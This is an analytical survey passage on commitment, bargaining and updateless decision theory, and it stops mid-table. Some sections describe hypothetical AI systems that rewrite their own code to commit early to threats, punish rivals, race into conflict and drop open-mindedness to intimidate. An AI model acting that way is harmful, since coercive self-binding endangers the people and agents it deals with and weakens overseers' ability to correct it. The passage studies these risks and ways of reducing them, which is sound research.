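Full commitment would be worth as much to households as a permanent 3.65% increase in private consumption. Raising the yearly chance of keeping promises from zero to 0.25 appears to bring only 13% of this benefit. (The source gives this figure for the probability of default, but the rest of its discussion makes sense only if it means commitment.) Most of the benefit comes when the government is already fairly reliable. The early gains look larger if one measures reliability by how long plans last, because raising the yearly chance from 0.9 to 0.95 extends the average life of a plan from ten years to twenty.

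Debortoli and Nunes tested whether the difference might arise because one government's decisions affect what the next can do. Capital could create such a link, since a factory lasts for decades and its owner has to worry about every future government. They created a similar link in the monetary model by adding past inflation. This moved the results slightly towards those of their fiscal model, but a large gap remained. Using years instead of quarters didn't close it either, and they concluded that monetary and fiscal policy may simply differ in this respect.

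Debortoli and Nunes also looked for a realistic probability that a government keeps its promises. A study by the political scientist Colin Rallings found that governments carried out about 63% of their manifesto pledges in Britain and 71% in Canada. Debortoli and Nunes suspect that both figures are too high for their purposes, because parties want to keep many of their pledges anyway. If so, real governments may be in the range where partial reliability improves tax policy only a little.

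These models assume that the public knows how reliable the government is. Schaumburg and Tambalotti also consider a case where the public is wrong about this. If people expect plans to last two quarters but the central bank sticks to its plan, it needs a much deeper recession to keep inflation close to the best path. Schaumburg and Tambalotti see this as a crude picture of the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, but they don't model how a bank could persuade people that it had changed. The bank is in the same position as an agent that pays every time while others still expect it to refuse.

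Their model allows for another reason to abandon a plan. The economists Flood and Isard had shown that a simple rule can work better with an escape clause for very large shocks. Schaumburg and Tambalotti suggest treating the probability of replanning as the chance of such a shock, after which the bank makes a new commitment instead of giving up on commitment. An ideal updateless agent would not need such a clause, because its policy already covers every shock it can conceive of. A real agent can't write a policy that complete, so it may deliberately keep its commitments less often.

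### Commitment through rising switching costs

These models all assume that players can commit. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) shows how the ability to commit can build up from the cost of changing one's mind. Two players announce what they intend to do on a fixed date. They can revise their announcements as often as they like, but the cost of revising rises as the date approaches. Near that date, it exceeds anything either player could gain by revising, so both are bound by their announcements.

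In the example, a company is considering entering a market, and the incumbent must decide whether to fight. The first number in each cell is the incumbent's payoff.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the entrant could commit first, it would enter, and the incumbent would get 5. If the incumbent could commit first, it would commit to fighting, the entrant would stay out, and the incumbent would get 10. If the players instead take turns over 20 units of time, and a revision at time $t$ lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by $t$, you can solve the game by working backwards.

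- After time 10, neither player will revise, because no revision can gain more than 10.
- Between times 5 and 10, an entrant facing a fight will withdraw, because this saves it 10. The incumbent will not start a fight in this period, because driving the entrant out would raise its payoff only from 5 to 10.
- Just before time 5, the incumbent would start a fight if the entrant were still in the market, since doing so costs slightly less than 5 and would make the entrant withdraw.
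- The entrant foresees this and would withdraw a moment earlier, when it is cheaper. It therefore stays out from the start.

The possibility of committing later is enough to keep the entrant away, so the incumbent never has to fight and gets 12, more than it could have got by committing first.

Caruana and Einav prove that a game of this kind with two players and two actions each almost always has just one equilibrium. That equilibrium doesn't depend on who moves first or on the exact timing, so long as both players can revise often enough. This removes the usual arbitrary assumption about who gets to commit, although move order can matter in some games with more players. The model also needs a known deadline and switching costs that eventually become prohibitive. Its players are ordinary updateful agents who keep to their announcements only because changing them would cost too much.

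### Combining commitment with flexibility

Sometimes an agent wants its later self to respond to new information but doesn't trust that self to use it well. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked what rule such an agent should impose. In their model, a saver doesn't yet know how much they will need to spend. The saver's later self will know but will also be tempted to spend too much, and no contract can depend on the need because nobody else can check it. Amador and his colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving. Under certain conditions on how the needs are distributed, the best rule is only that minimum, and the later self may save any amount above it.

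For example, suppose you have $100 to divide between this year and next, and your satisfaction each year grows with the logarithm of what you spend. Next year has a weight of 1. This year's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 1, and you will learn it only when the year begins. By your present standards, you should spend between $20 and $50 this year, depending on that weight. But your later self will give next year only 80% of its proper weight, and so will want to spend between $24 and $56. The best rule is to spend no more than about $45 this year and save the rest. This lets your later self spend as much as it wants in just over half of cases, but it holds you back in the rare years when you should spend $50.

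An updateless agent with stable aims would not need this savings rule, because it could trust itself to spend more only when its circumstances called for it. The saver's aims change, so updateless theory does not cover the case. But a real agent that doubts its own later judgement has a similar reason to limit what it commits to. The savings rule leaves some choices open and allows no exceptions on the rest, which is different from following a complete plan 80% of the time.

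## Game models of agents who race to commit

Being the only side that can commit is a great advantage in bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes how a union might gain this advantage. Its officials plan to insist on $2 and expect management to offer $1.60, so they persuade the members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The negotiators can then no longer settle for $1.60 even if they want to, and management has to give way or accept a strike. Schelling also warned that both sides might do this, each unaware of the other's commitment, and end up with demands that no agreement could satisfy.

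### Chicken against a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Suppose Alice plays against a perfect predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if it swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The predictor dares only if it foresees that she would respond by swerving.

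| Alice's policy | What the predictor does | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever it does | Swerves | 0 |
| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | Dares | −1 |

If Alice is updateful, she swerves when she sees the predictor dare, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor foresees this, so it dares. If she is updateless, she would dare even after seeing the predictor dare, so the predictor swerves and she doesn't have to risk a crash.

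Her advantage depends on an accurate prediction. If the predictor is right with probability $r$, her average loss is $10(1-r)$ if she always dares and $r$ if she responds to what she sees. Always daring is therefore better only if $r$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. It also leads to a crash if the predictor dares regardless of what she will do.

In this game, a second driver who can also commit replaces the predictor. Each driver must decide whether to commit to daring before learning what the other has decided. A driver who waits will swerve if they learn that the other has committed. If both wait, each is equally likely to end up swerving, so each has an expected payoff of −0.5.

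| | The other driver commits | The other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| You commit | −10 | 0 |
| You wait | −1 | −0.5 |

If you think the other driver will commit with probability $p$, committing is worth $-10p$ and waiting is worth $-0.5-0.5p$. Committing is better if $p$ is below 1/19, or about 5%. Suppose both drivers estimate $p$ at 2%. Each expects to lose 0.2 by committing and 0.51 by waiting, so both commit and lose 10. If both had estimated $p$ at 10%, both would have waited. Each driver followed the policy that was ex ante optimal under their own prior, and they crashed because both priors were wrong about the other driver.

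### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this danger is general. He used "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even if someone's past wrongdoing created their present options. He called such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control the other, so each has an incentive to commit as early as possible, even though they would do better collectively if they all learned more first.

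Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on how much it has learned about the other side's commitments by then, not on clock time. An agent can learn about them just by thinking, without observing anything. Suppose Alice works out how her opponent reasons and concludes that it is going to dare. If she is updateful, she now wants to swerve. An opponent that can follow her reasoning will foresee this, so it can safely dare. If she had committed to daring before she began to think about her opponent, it might have swerved instead.

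Both players have a reason to stop thinking early, because even a little elementary game theory might reveal something that makes them want to give in. Becoming updateless is attractive for the same reason, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

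These rules can disagree widely. Suppose the two systems can divide $100, but the second can use at most $50. An equal split maximises the product of their payoffs, so the Nash solution gives them $50 each. The most they could get is $100 and $50 respectively, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about $67 and $33. If each system has committed to the rule that favours it, they demand about $117 between them, and each sees the other as a bully it has committed to punish. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet years later and end up in all-out war.

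One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Another is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people can't easily make themselves do such things, whereas a program can alter its own code, and that AI systems may have less reason to worry about retaliation or their reputations. These replies show how a race could happen but not how likely one is, and Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious. Kokotajlo had also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution was not binding.

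### Bargainers who try to bind themselves

In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), the economists Ellingsen and Miettinen modeled the same problem more precisely. They found that two rational bargainers who both know exactly how much there is to divide are very likely to disagree if each can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In 2008 they published a version in which attempts to commit can fail.

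Suppose two agents are dividing $100 and would split it equally if neither were committed. They decide simultaneously whether to try to commit to accepting no less than some amount. An attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, independently of whether the other agent's attempt succeeds. If only one succeeds, the other accepts whatever is left. If both succeed and their demands add up to more than $100, neither gets anything.

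*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) explains why nobody in this model commits to a moderate demand. Instead of committing to $50 or less, you would do at least as well by staying flexible and saving the cost. The same is true for the other bargainer, so any two successful commitments will add up to more than $100. Your commitment can therefore help you only if the other bargainer has none, and then you might as well demand the full $100. This leaves two sensible choices, which have the following values when $q$ is 0.8.

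| | The other stays flexible | The other tries to take everything |
|---|---|---|
| You stay flexible | $50 | $10 |
| You try to take everything | $90 − c | $18 − c |

If an attempt costs less than $8, you do better by trying to take everything, whether or not the other bargainer tries. Both therefore try, and the probability that both succeed and end up in conflict is $q^2$, or 64% here. Each expects $18 minus the cost of trying, although they could have had $50 each. If trying costs little enough that both still do it, the probability of conflict rises from 25% when attempts succeed half the time to about 90% when they succeed 95% of the time, so a more reliable way to commit leaves both bargainers poorer on average.

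If attempts to commit never fail, trying to commit is no longer worthwhile against someone who is sure to demand everything, since you would get nothing either way and pay for the attempt. One side can therefore take the whole $100 without resistance, but only if both know which of them will give in. If both must follow the same strategy, the only stable outcome is for each to commit with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and not committing. If committing costs $1, that probability is 98%, they end in conflict 96% of the time, and each gains $1 on average.

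Ellingsen and Miettinen's result depends on neither bargainer seeing what the other attempts. Miettinen describes later models, by Li and by Chung and Wood, in which one side sees the other's attempt before deciding whether to make its own. In the example above, if trying costs almost nothing, the first bargainer can attempt to commit to about $87.50. The second then expects about $20 from staying flexible and no more from trying to take everything, so there is no conflict. The first bargainer still does much better than the second, but has a reason not to demand everything. This works only if the second can see exactly what the first is demanding, because even a little noise in that observation can bring the conflict back.

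An agent that commits before considering its opponent gives up this protection. Moving first is safe if the opponent will see the move and respond to it, but an opponent that is also trying to move first may do neither.

With more than two parties, the outcome depends on how many have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a group whose members can each attempt a short-lived commitment before every round of talks. When agreement must be unanimous, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists, and often no other kind does. Letting even one member be outvoted removes the delay completely, because members then compete for a place in the winning majority and anyone who demands too much gets left out. Two bargainers can't avoid delay this way, because any agreement between them has to be unanimous.

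Other assumptions give more hopeful results even for two players. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment comes from what a player would lose by backing down, which depends on what the players have demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. The probability $q^2$ therefore applies to one way of committing and is not a general estimate of how often rational agents will fight.

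Experimental evidence also suggests that people don't demand everything just because they can. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some games the responder could first commit to a minimum share, and in others both could do so at the same time. These commitments could not fail.

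Theory predicted that responders who could commit would demand €10, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal. Responders instead committed to demanding about half the money or slightly more. When both sides could commit, both tended to choose half, even though proposers had nothing to gain by committing. In the later rounds, pairs in both games with commitments lost almost no money, while pairs without commitments still lost a lot to rejected offers.

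The experiment gave people an obvious fair division, which Kokotajlo's two AI systems lacked. Miettinen's survey notes that when several ideas of fairness are plausible, people may each commit to the one that suits them, and that many experiments of this kind show delay. The results therefore fit both the hope that a shared standard can prevent a race to commit and the worry that a race may occur without one.

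### Whether being updateless solves the problem

Some people expect very advanced AI systems to avoid conflict with each other by being updateless. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless theories, argued against this in 2024. Two updateless agents may have different priors, and each may believe that the other is probably meek and so commit to aggression. They can then crash like the two drivers, even though each has followed its theory perfectly. Soto compared such agents to gamblers who stake everything on their initial beliefs.

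Yudkowsky replied that Soto had wrongly made updatelessness sound like a fear of learning. An updateless agent can learn a fact without having to act on it, so in Yudkowsky's view it should never need to stay ignorant unless someone deliberately punishes it for knowing something.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said that the talk of fear was partly a simplification for lay readers. The difficulty is deciding in advance which facts should influence what the agent does. If Alice lets her action depend on her opponent's, she can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit her. If she doesn't, she can't be exploited this way but may crash. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently and may fail to coordinate.

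Soto's answer seems right. Suppose two updateless drivers have both committed to daring, and each then learns everything about the other. They now know they will crash. Neither is afraid of this knowledge, but their policies don't allow them to act on it. Yudkowsky's point does not show that an updateless agent chose a good policy for meeting another updateless agent.

Yudkowsky also expects that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. Soto doubts that the effect of intelligence is so simple. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a fixed opponent, but not a copy of yourself. Smarter agents would be better at finding ways to cooperate, but also at finding ways to take a little more for themselves. It's still an open question which effect is larger, and both sides gave only general reasons for their answers.

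One of Soto's readers suggested a policy between always giving in to a bully and always fighting back. In the game with two drivers, a bully who commits to daring would have got −0.5 by waiting. If you refuse to swerve just over 5% of the time against such a bully, the bully expects to lose slightly more than 0.5 by committing, and so has no reason to do it. When you carry out this policy, you lose about 1.45 on average, compared with 1 if you always swerve, so it adds fairly little to your losses. But it deters only a bully who predicts your policy and responds to it. Soto pointed out that the other side might instead have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

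### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Both drivers would be safer if each could commit to daring only against someone who won't agree to share. Such a commitment has to refer to the other side's commitment, which may refer back to the first. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how computer programs can do this without an endless loop. In his model, each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code.

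In Chicken, for example, a driver could submit a program with the instruction: "If the other program is identical to this one, let a shared coin toss decide who swerves. Otherwise, dare." If both drivers submit it, they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of −0.5. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who dares and gets at most −1, so neither has a reason to switch. The drivers no longer gain by moving first, because each program already contains a response to any program the other might submit.

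Adam Kalai and colleagues proved more generally in 2010 that if players can make their commitments depend on each other's in a suitable way, they can sustain practically any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. These outcomes include the efficient ones that Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers fail to reach.

The theorem also allows very unfair agreements. In Chicken, a player can always secure −1 by swerving. A pair of programs under which Alice's opponent always swerves for her is therefore just as stable as the pair that tosses a coin, provided that Alice's program dares against any other program. The theorem shows that a good agreement can hold, but not which agreement the players will reach, and they may well race to settle that. If they choose their programs separately, with different agreements in mind, neither program will be the one the other requires,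 and they will crash.

Requiring an exact copy makes this worse, since two people could write the same rule in slightly different code and still crash. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program for the prisoner's dilemma in 2019. With a small probability, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every level has some chance of ending the process. If that chance is 2%, they need 50 levels on average. They will cooperate even if their code looks quite different. The meaning of cooperation is less obvious in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players still have to agree on who should swerve.

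Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding. Each party could then confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have decided. This would give two drivers who had both committed not to swerve a chance to notice before they crashed. The proposal requires an authority or a shared custom strong enough to stop anyone from binding themselves sooner. Without careful design, the parties could also race to be the last to withdraw.

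All these schemes need commitments that the other side can inspect. Programs can meet this condition if each player can verify that the code it was shown is the code that will run. People and governments can write conditional contracts, but they can't show anyone all of their reasoning.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to make conflict less harmful without first settling who should win. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for at least one party and worse for none. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that is certain to leave nobody worse off, however the players would have acted without it.

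Suppose two owners each send a representative to play Chicken, and neither owner knows how the representatives will behave. The owners agree that if both representatives dare, each side will forfeit 3 instead of crashing and losing 10. They instruct the representatives to treat the forfeit as they would have treated a crash. Each owner then loses 7 less if the representatives would have crashed, and nothing changes if either would have swerved. Both owners can accept this without agreeing on how likely a crash was or which of them deserves to win.

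The instruction to the representatives is essential. Suppose they decide whether to commit in the same way as the two drivers above, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit. If each would lose 10 in a clash, both wait, and each loses 0.5 on average. If they know that they would lose only 3 and act accordingly, committing looks better than waiting, so both commit and each loses 3. Reducing the loss from a clash has made clashes more common and left the owners worse off than if they had not changed the game.

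Each owner must be able to check the other's instructions, because an owner whose representative secretly treats the forfeit as a small loss can be bolder than one whose representative treats it as a crash. There may also be several safe improvements. The owners could agree to forfeit 3 each, or 1 and 5, and choosing between these is another bargaining problem that they could fail to solve.

DiGiovanni, with Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, addressed this last difficulty in 2024. They studied programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if they are heading for an outcome that is bad for both. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both players the lowest payoff they could each get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken this is the −1 that a driver gets by swerving alone, so two aggressive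 programs could limit their losses to 1 each instead of 10. The players don't need to agree in advance on a particular improvement. But renegotiation can't guarantee them more than that lowest payoff, so a player may still get only what it would have got by giving in.

Safe Pareto improvements therefore limit the damage from a race, but players still have a reason to race. They also must be adopted before the players make commitments that rule them out. Soto suggests that if a new AI system seemed about to rush into a naive commitment, people could teach it about safe Pareto improvements, and is fairly confident that it could learn about them safely. Research on how to apply them continues, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems, published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026.

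## Models of committing with a wrong or incomplete prior

The two drivers in the last section crashed even though each followed the best policy by their own prior. An updateless agent can discover that its prior was badly mistaken and still carry out the policy that was best by that prior, because it chose the policy before the discovery. Demski argued in *in defense of open minded udt* that this makes the theory's success on puzzles like counterfactual mugging "somewhat imaginary". When we say that an updateless agent pays Omega, we assume that its prior matches the odds in the story and contains nothing else that could affect the decision. A real agent would start with a prior that covered many other possibilities and would have to learn that it was in such a story.

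### The same coin toss every week

Suppose Omega tosses a coin, it lands heads, and you pay the $100. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. It says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week you would have paid after heads.

Under the prior, each payment has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. This value is the same every week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski assumes that you can afford the payments, that every dollar matters equally, and that you discount later money enough to keep the totals finite. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 and received nothing. Demski expected many people who had happily paid once to feel foolish by the hundredth week. They might feel worse if Omega had used a digit of pi, because the world in which they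 would have been rewarded is then logically impossible.

Several readers were not persuaded. One saw nothing wrong with paying every week, and another thought the case was no different from a single request for a recurring payment. A third would keep paying for the coin but leaned towards never paying for the digit. Demski conceded that the example "only communicates the intuition to people who already have it".

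The readers have a point. The prior in this example is correct because the coin was fair, and losing $100 a week on one fair toss is no more of a mistake than losing once at higher stakes. The example shows how long an updateless agent will keep paying for a possibility it knows to be false, but we need a different case to see what happens when the prior is bad.

### Lizard World

In Demski's other case, the agent has a bad prior. It initially thought it might end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would (apart from responding to this reward). The agent actually lives on Earth, where Omega offers it the original game, with $100 at stake against $1,000.

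On Earth, the policy of paying is worth $450. Let $q$ be the prior probability of Lizard World and $R$ the lizards' reward. The agent refuses Omega whenever

$$qR>450(1-q).$$

If $q$ is one half, any reward above $450 is enough. If $q$ is one in a million, the reward has to be about $450 million, but a hypothesis can include a reward that large. The agent refuses Omega even if it has lived on Earth for years and is certain that it will never meet a lizard. This is because the reward would go to the version of itself that woke up in Lizard World, and depends on what the version on Earth does.

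An agent could avoid this by starting with a narrow prior, but then it could learn very little. Theorists often imagine an ideal learner starting from the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, and more to those with shorter programs. A prior that broad includes many strange worlds like the lizards'. Demski concludes that an updateless agent that starts with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, meaning that what it finds out about its own world won't govern what it does.

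One reader objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. For example, an agent might start out convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents were significantly worse off, because they face the apple problem too and Lizard World is harder to deal with. An updateful agent at least stops caring about a hypothesis once it has ruled it out.

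Another reader suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out, with as many lizards punishing a given act as rewarding it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Demski instead made the more cautious claim that an updateless agent with a broad prior will often be influenced more by possibilities we would call delusional than by what it knows about its own situation.

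A limit on how good any outcome can be would also help. If no reward could be worth more than $1 million to the agent, Lizard World would change the agent's behaviour only if the agent gave it a prior probability above about 1 in 2,200. Demski noted that the lizards might have to spread a limited reward over good behaviour in many worlds, leaving less of it to depend on what the agent does on Earth. But they could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse every such offer in every world.

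### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two conditions that an updateless agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let $P_0$ be the agent's original prior, and let $P_n$ be the result of updating that prior on everything the agent has observed up to time $n$.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learning-UDT | For every $n$, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones judged from $P_n$. |
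| Eventual Learning | At each time $t$, the agent chooses the best policy judged from $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ never decreases and grows without limit. |

Learning-UDT requires that the same actions eventually be best under the original prior and every updated one. This is impossible when Omega returns every week, because you should always pay under $P_0$ but never pay under any prior that takes account of the heads. An agent can therefore meet the condition only if its prior excludes possibilities that remain linked in this way forever.

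Eventual Learning changes how the agent chooses instead. For example, an agent could update on each observation one year after making it. It would pay Omega for 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then stop. After a year on Earth, it would also stop trying to please the lizards. But if Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. The condition sets no minimum delay, so an agent with no delay, which is fully updateful, would also satisfy it. Demski had slower learning in mind and did not firmly endorse the condition as a requirement of rationality.

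### The wish to self-modify returns

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic objects that any agent that updates will want to change itself to stop updating. The agent with the one-year delay shows why. If the weekly game will last two years, the agent foresees before the toss that it will stop paying after the first year. Without discounting, the second year's payments are worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 by its present beliefs, so it would give up almost that much to bind itself to make them.

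The theorems that updateless agents have no wish to modify themselves rest on strong assumptions. Demski also replied persuasively to a critic who had said that an updateless agent departs from what would be best in its actual situation only for a good reason. He answered that the reason comes from the agent's prior, so it is good only if the prior is good. An agent that starts with a broad prior might well realise this and modify itself to learn more.

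The critic says an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. But Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of the beliefs she will hold next year. The critic answers that she should treat next year's beliefs as one more observation and decide now how she would act on each set of beliefs she might hold. Demski doubts that a limited agent could represent all the beliefs it might later hold, let alone plan for each of them.

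To support this, Demski imagines that we know exactly what people value and have to choose a prior for an updateless AI. The critic recommends giving it our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that gave them equal weight forever would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and drop the other. We are also unsure which prior we endorse, so by the same reasoning we should not be updateless about that either.

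A reader replied that this kind of updating is no safer than any other. Someone could punish you for learning which beliefs you endorse, just as they could for learning how a coin fell, and you can't tell in general which updates are safe. Demski hoped for a compromise in which an agent accepts Omega's repeated offer only some of the time. The reader pointed out that this divides the decisions between two ways of choosing, and the agent must still use one or the other for each decision.

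Another reader proposed that an agent keep to its prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would always pay in the coin case but eventually stop paying in the digit-of-pi case. This avoids endless sacrifices for contradictory worlds, but it doesn't help with Lizard World, which is strange but not contradictory.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

A prior can also be incomplete. Awareness growth is coming to conceive of a possibility one had not considered at all, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an example based on the introduction of a moth to Australia in the 1920s to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Their conservationist wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest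 itself. (The real moth worked well, but some other introductions did not.)

An agent that commits in a hurry is especially likely to overlook something. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that early AI systems might commit to a bargaining policy before they have conceived of others' ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo's two AI systems could easily make this mistake, since each may never have thought of the other's definition of bullying.

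Macé and colleagues study this problem in a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first, with the payoffs from the last section. They add a "crazy" type of predictor that dares regardless of Alice's policy. This type includes predictors that dare by mistake. Let $p$ be Alice's prior probability that she faces a crazy predictor.

If Alice's policy is always to dare, an ordinary predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10. The policy is therefore worth $-10p$. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor dare, and she gets −1 for certain. Swerving is better when

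$$-1>-10p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{1}{10}.$$

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She is sure that daring will make the predictor swerve, so she adopts the policy of always daring. Then she sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. Macé and colleagues define three kinds of updateless agent, which differ in how they respond to such a discovery.

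- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. Alice dares and crashes.
- An ex ante optimal open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility. It then follows the policy that looks best from that revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done.
- An unexploitable open-minded agent does the same unless revising its policy would let an opponent take advantage of it. In that case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery.

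An open-minded Alice revises her prior by considering only how probable crazy predictors should have seemed at the start. This is different from updating, because an updateful Alice would swerve as soon as she saw the predictor dare, however unlikely she had thought crazy predictors were.

| What Alice does when the predictor dares | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value if $p$ is 50% | Value if $p$ is 5% |
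|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice thinks she should have given the two types equal odds, she swerves. If she thinks 5% would have been right, she still dares, even though the predictor has already dared. She then remains updateless and, in this game, acts the same as a closed-minded agent.

### How an ordinary predictor exploits open-mindedness

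An ordinary predictor can foresee how Alice's thinking will develop. If it swerves, she never thinks of crazy predictors. If it dares, she thinks of them, decides that $p$ should have been above 1/10, and swerves. The predictor therefore dares, and Alice gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

The unexploitable agent avoids this by continuing to dare, so an ordinary predictor leaves it alone. But if the predictor is crazy, the agent crashes despite having realised this might happen. With $p$ at 50%, its policy has an expected value of −5 under the prior it now accepts, compared with −1 for swerving.

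Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal when its awareness can grow, and they prefer optimality. Alice swerves because swerving is the better policy across both kinds of predictor under the prior she now thinks she should have had. Swerving means losing 1 to an ordinary predictor but avoids losing 10 to a crazy one, and she would have accepted that tradeoff if she had known about both from the start.

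I find this argument convincing as far as it goes.

It also limits what an opponent can achieve by making Alice aware of new possibilities, because a possibility changes her behaviour only if it deserved enough weight from the start. A predictor should therefore not be able to make her swerve by inventing a far-fetched danger.

The weak point is Alice's ability to judge what she should have believed. She thinks of crazy predictors just as one seems to be driving at her, and she has to set $p$ as if she had not seen it. If what she has seen pushes her estimate up, she is updating without realising it. She may then swerve even though the correct figure was 5%, and any ordinary predictor that understands this weakness can exploit it.

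Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. They identify three possible reasons, at least one of which must hold:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

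The last reason is likely to apply in a commitment race. An agent that wants to intimidate its opponents gains by showing that no new idea will change its mind, so the pressure to commit early could also make agents give up open-mindedness.

### Choosing probabilities for new possibilities

The Chicken example depends on whether $p$ is above 1/10, but the standard rules for changing beliefs don't determine what $p$ should be. Updating redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. Alice initially gave ordinary predictors a probability of 1, leaving none for any other kind.

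The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that new possibilities should not change the relative probabilities of old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of a cinema showing a foreign film. You think the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. You had considered only thrillers and comedies, but now you realise it might be a drama. According to the rule, you should still think German is twice as likely as French.

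Even if this is right, it doesn't tell Alice how likely a drama is, which is the probability she needs. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and adds a further assumption to narrow them down. If Alice had thought of several kinds of ordinary predictor, the rule would preserve their relative odds but leave $p$ undetermined.

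The rule also has counterexamples. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* describes one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give "Bob" and "a tenant" a probability of one half each. Then you realize there may be another tenant. The rule requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero, which is absurd.

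Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule can require you to keep your old beliefs and change only what is new. Becoming aware of a new possibility can change how you understand the relations between the old ones, so you can't neatly separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing the process into two stages, in which you first revise your picture of what is possible and then extend your probabilities to it.

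Pettigrew took another approach, examining what the main arguments for ordinary updating imply about awareness growth. These arguments all support the same rule for new evidence but have different implications for new possibilities. Applied to Alice, they give the following results.

| Rule | What it requires | What it means for Alice |
|---|---|---|
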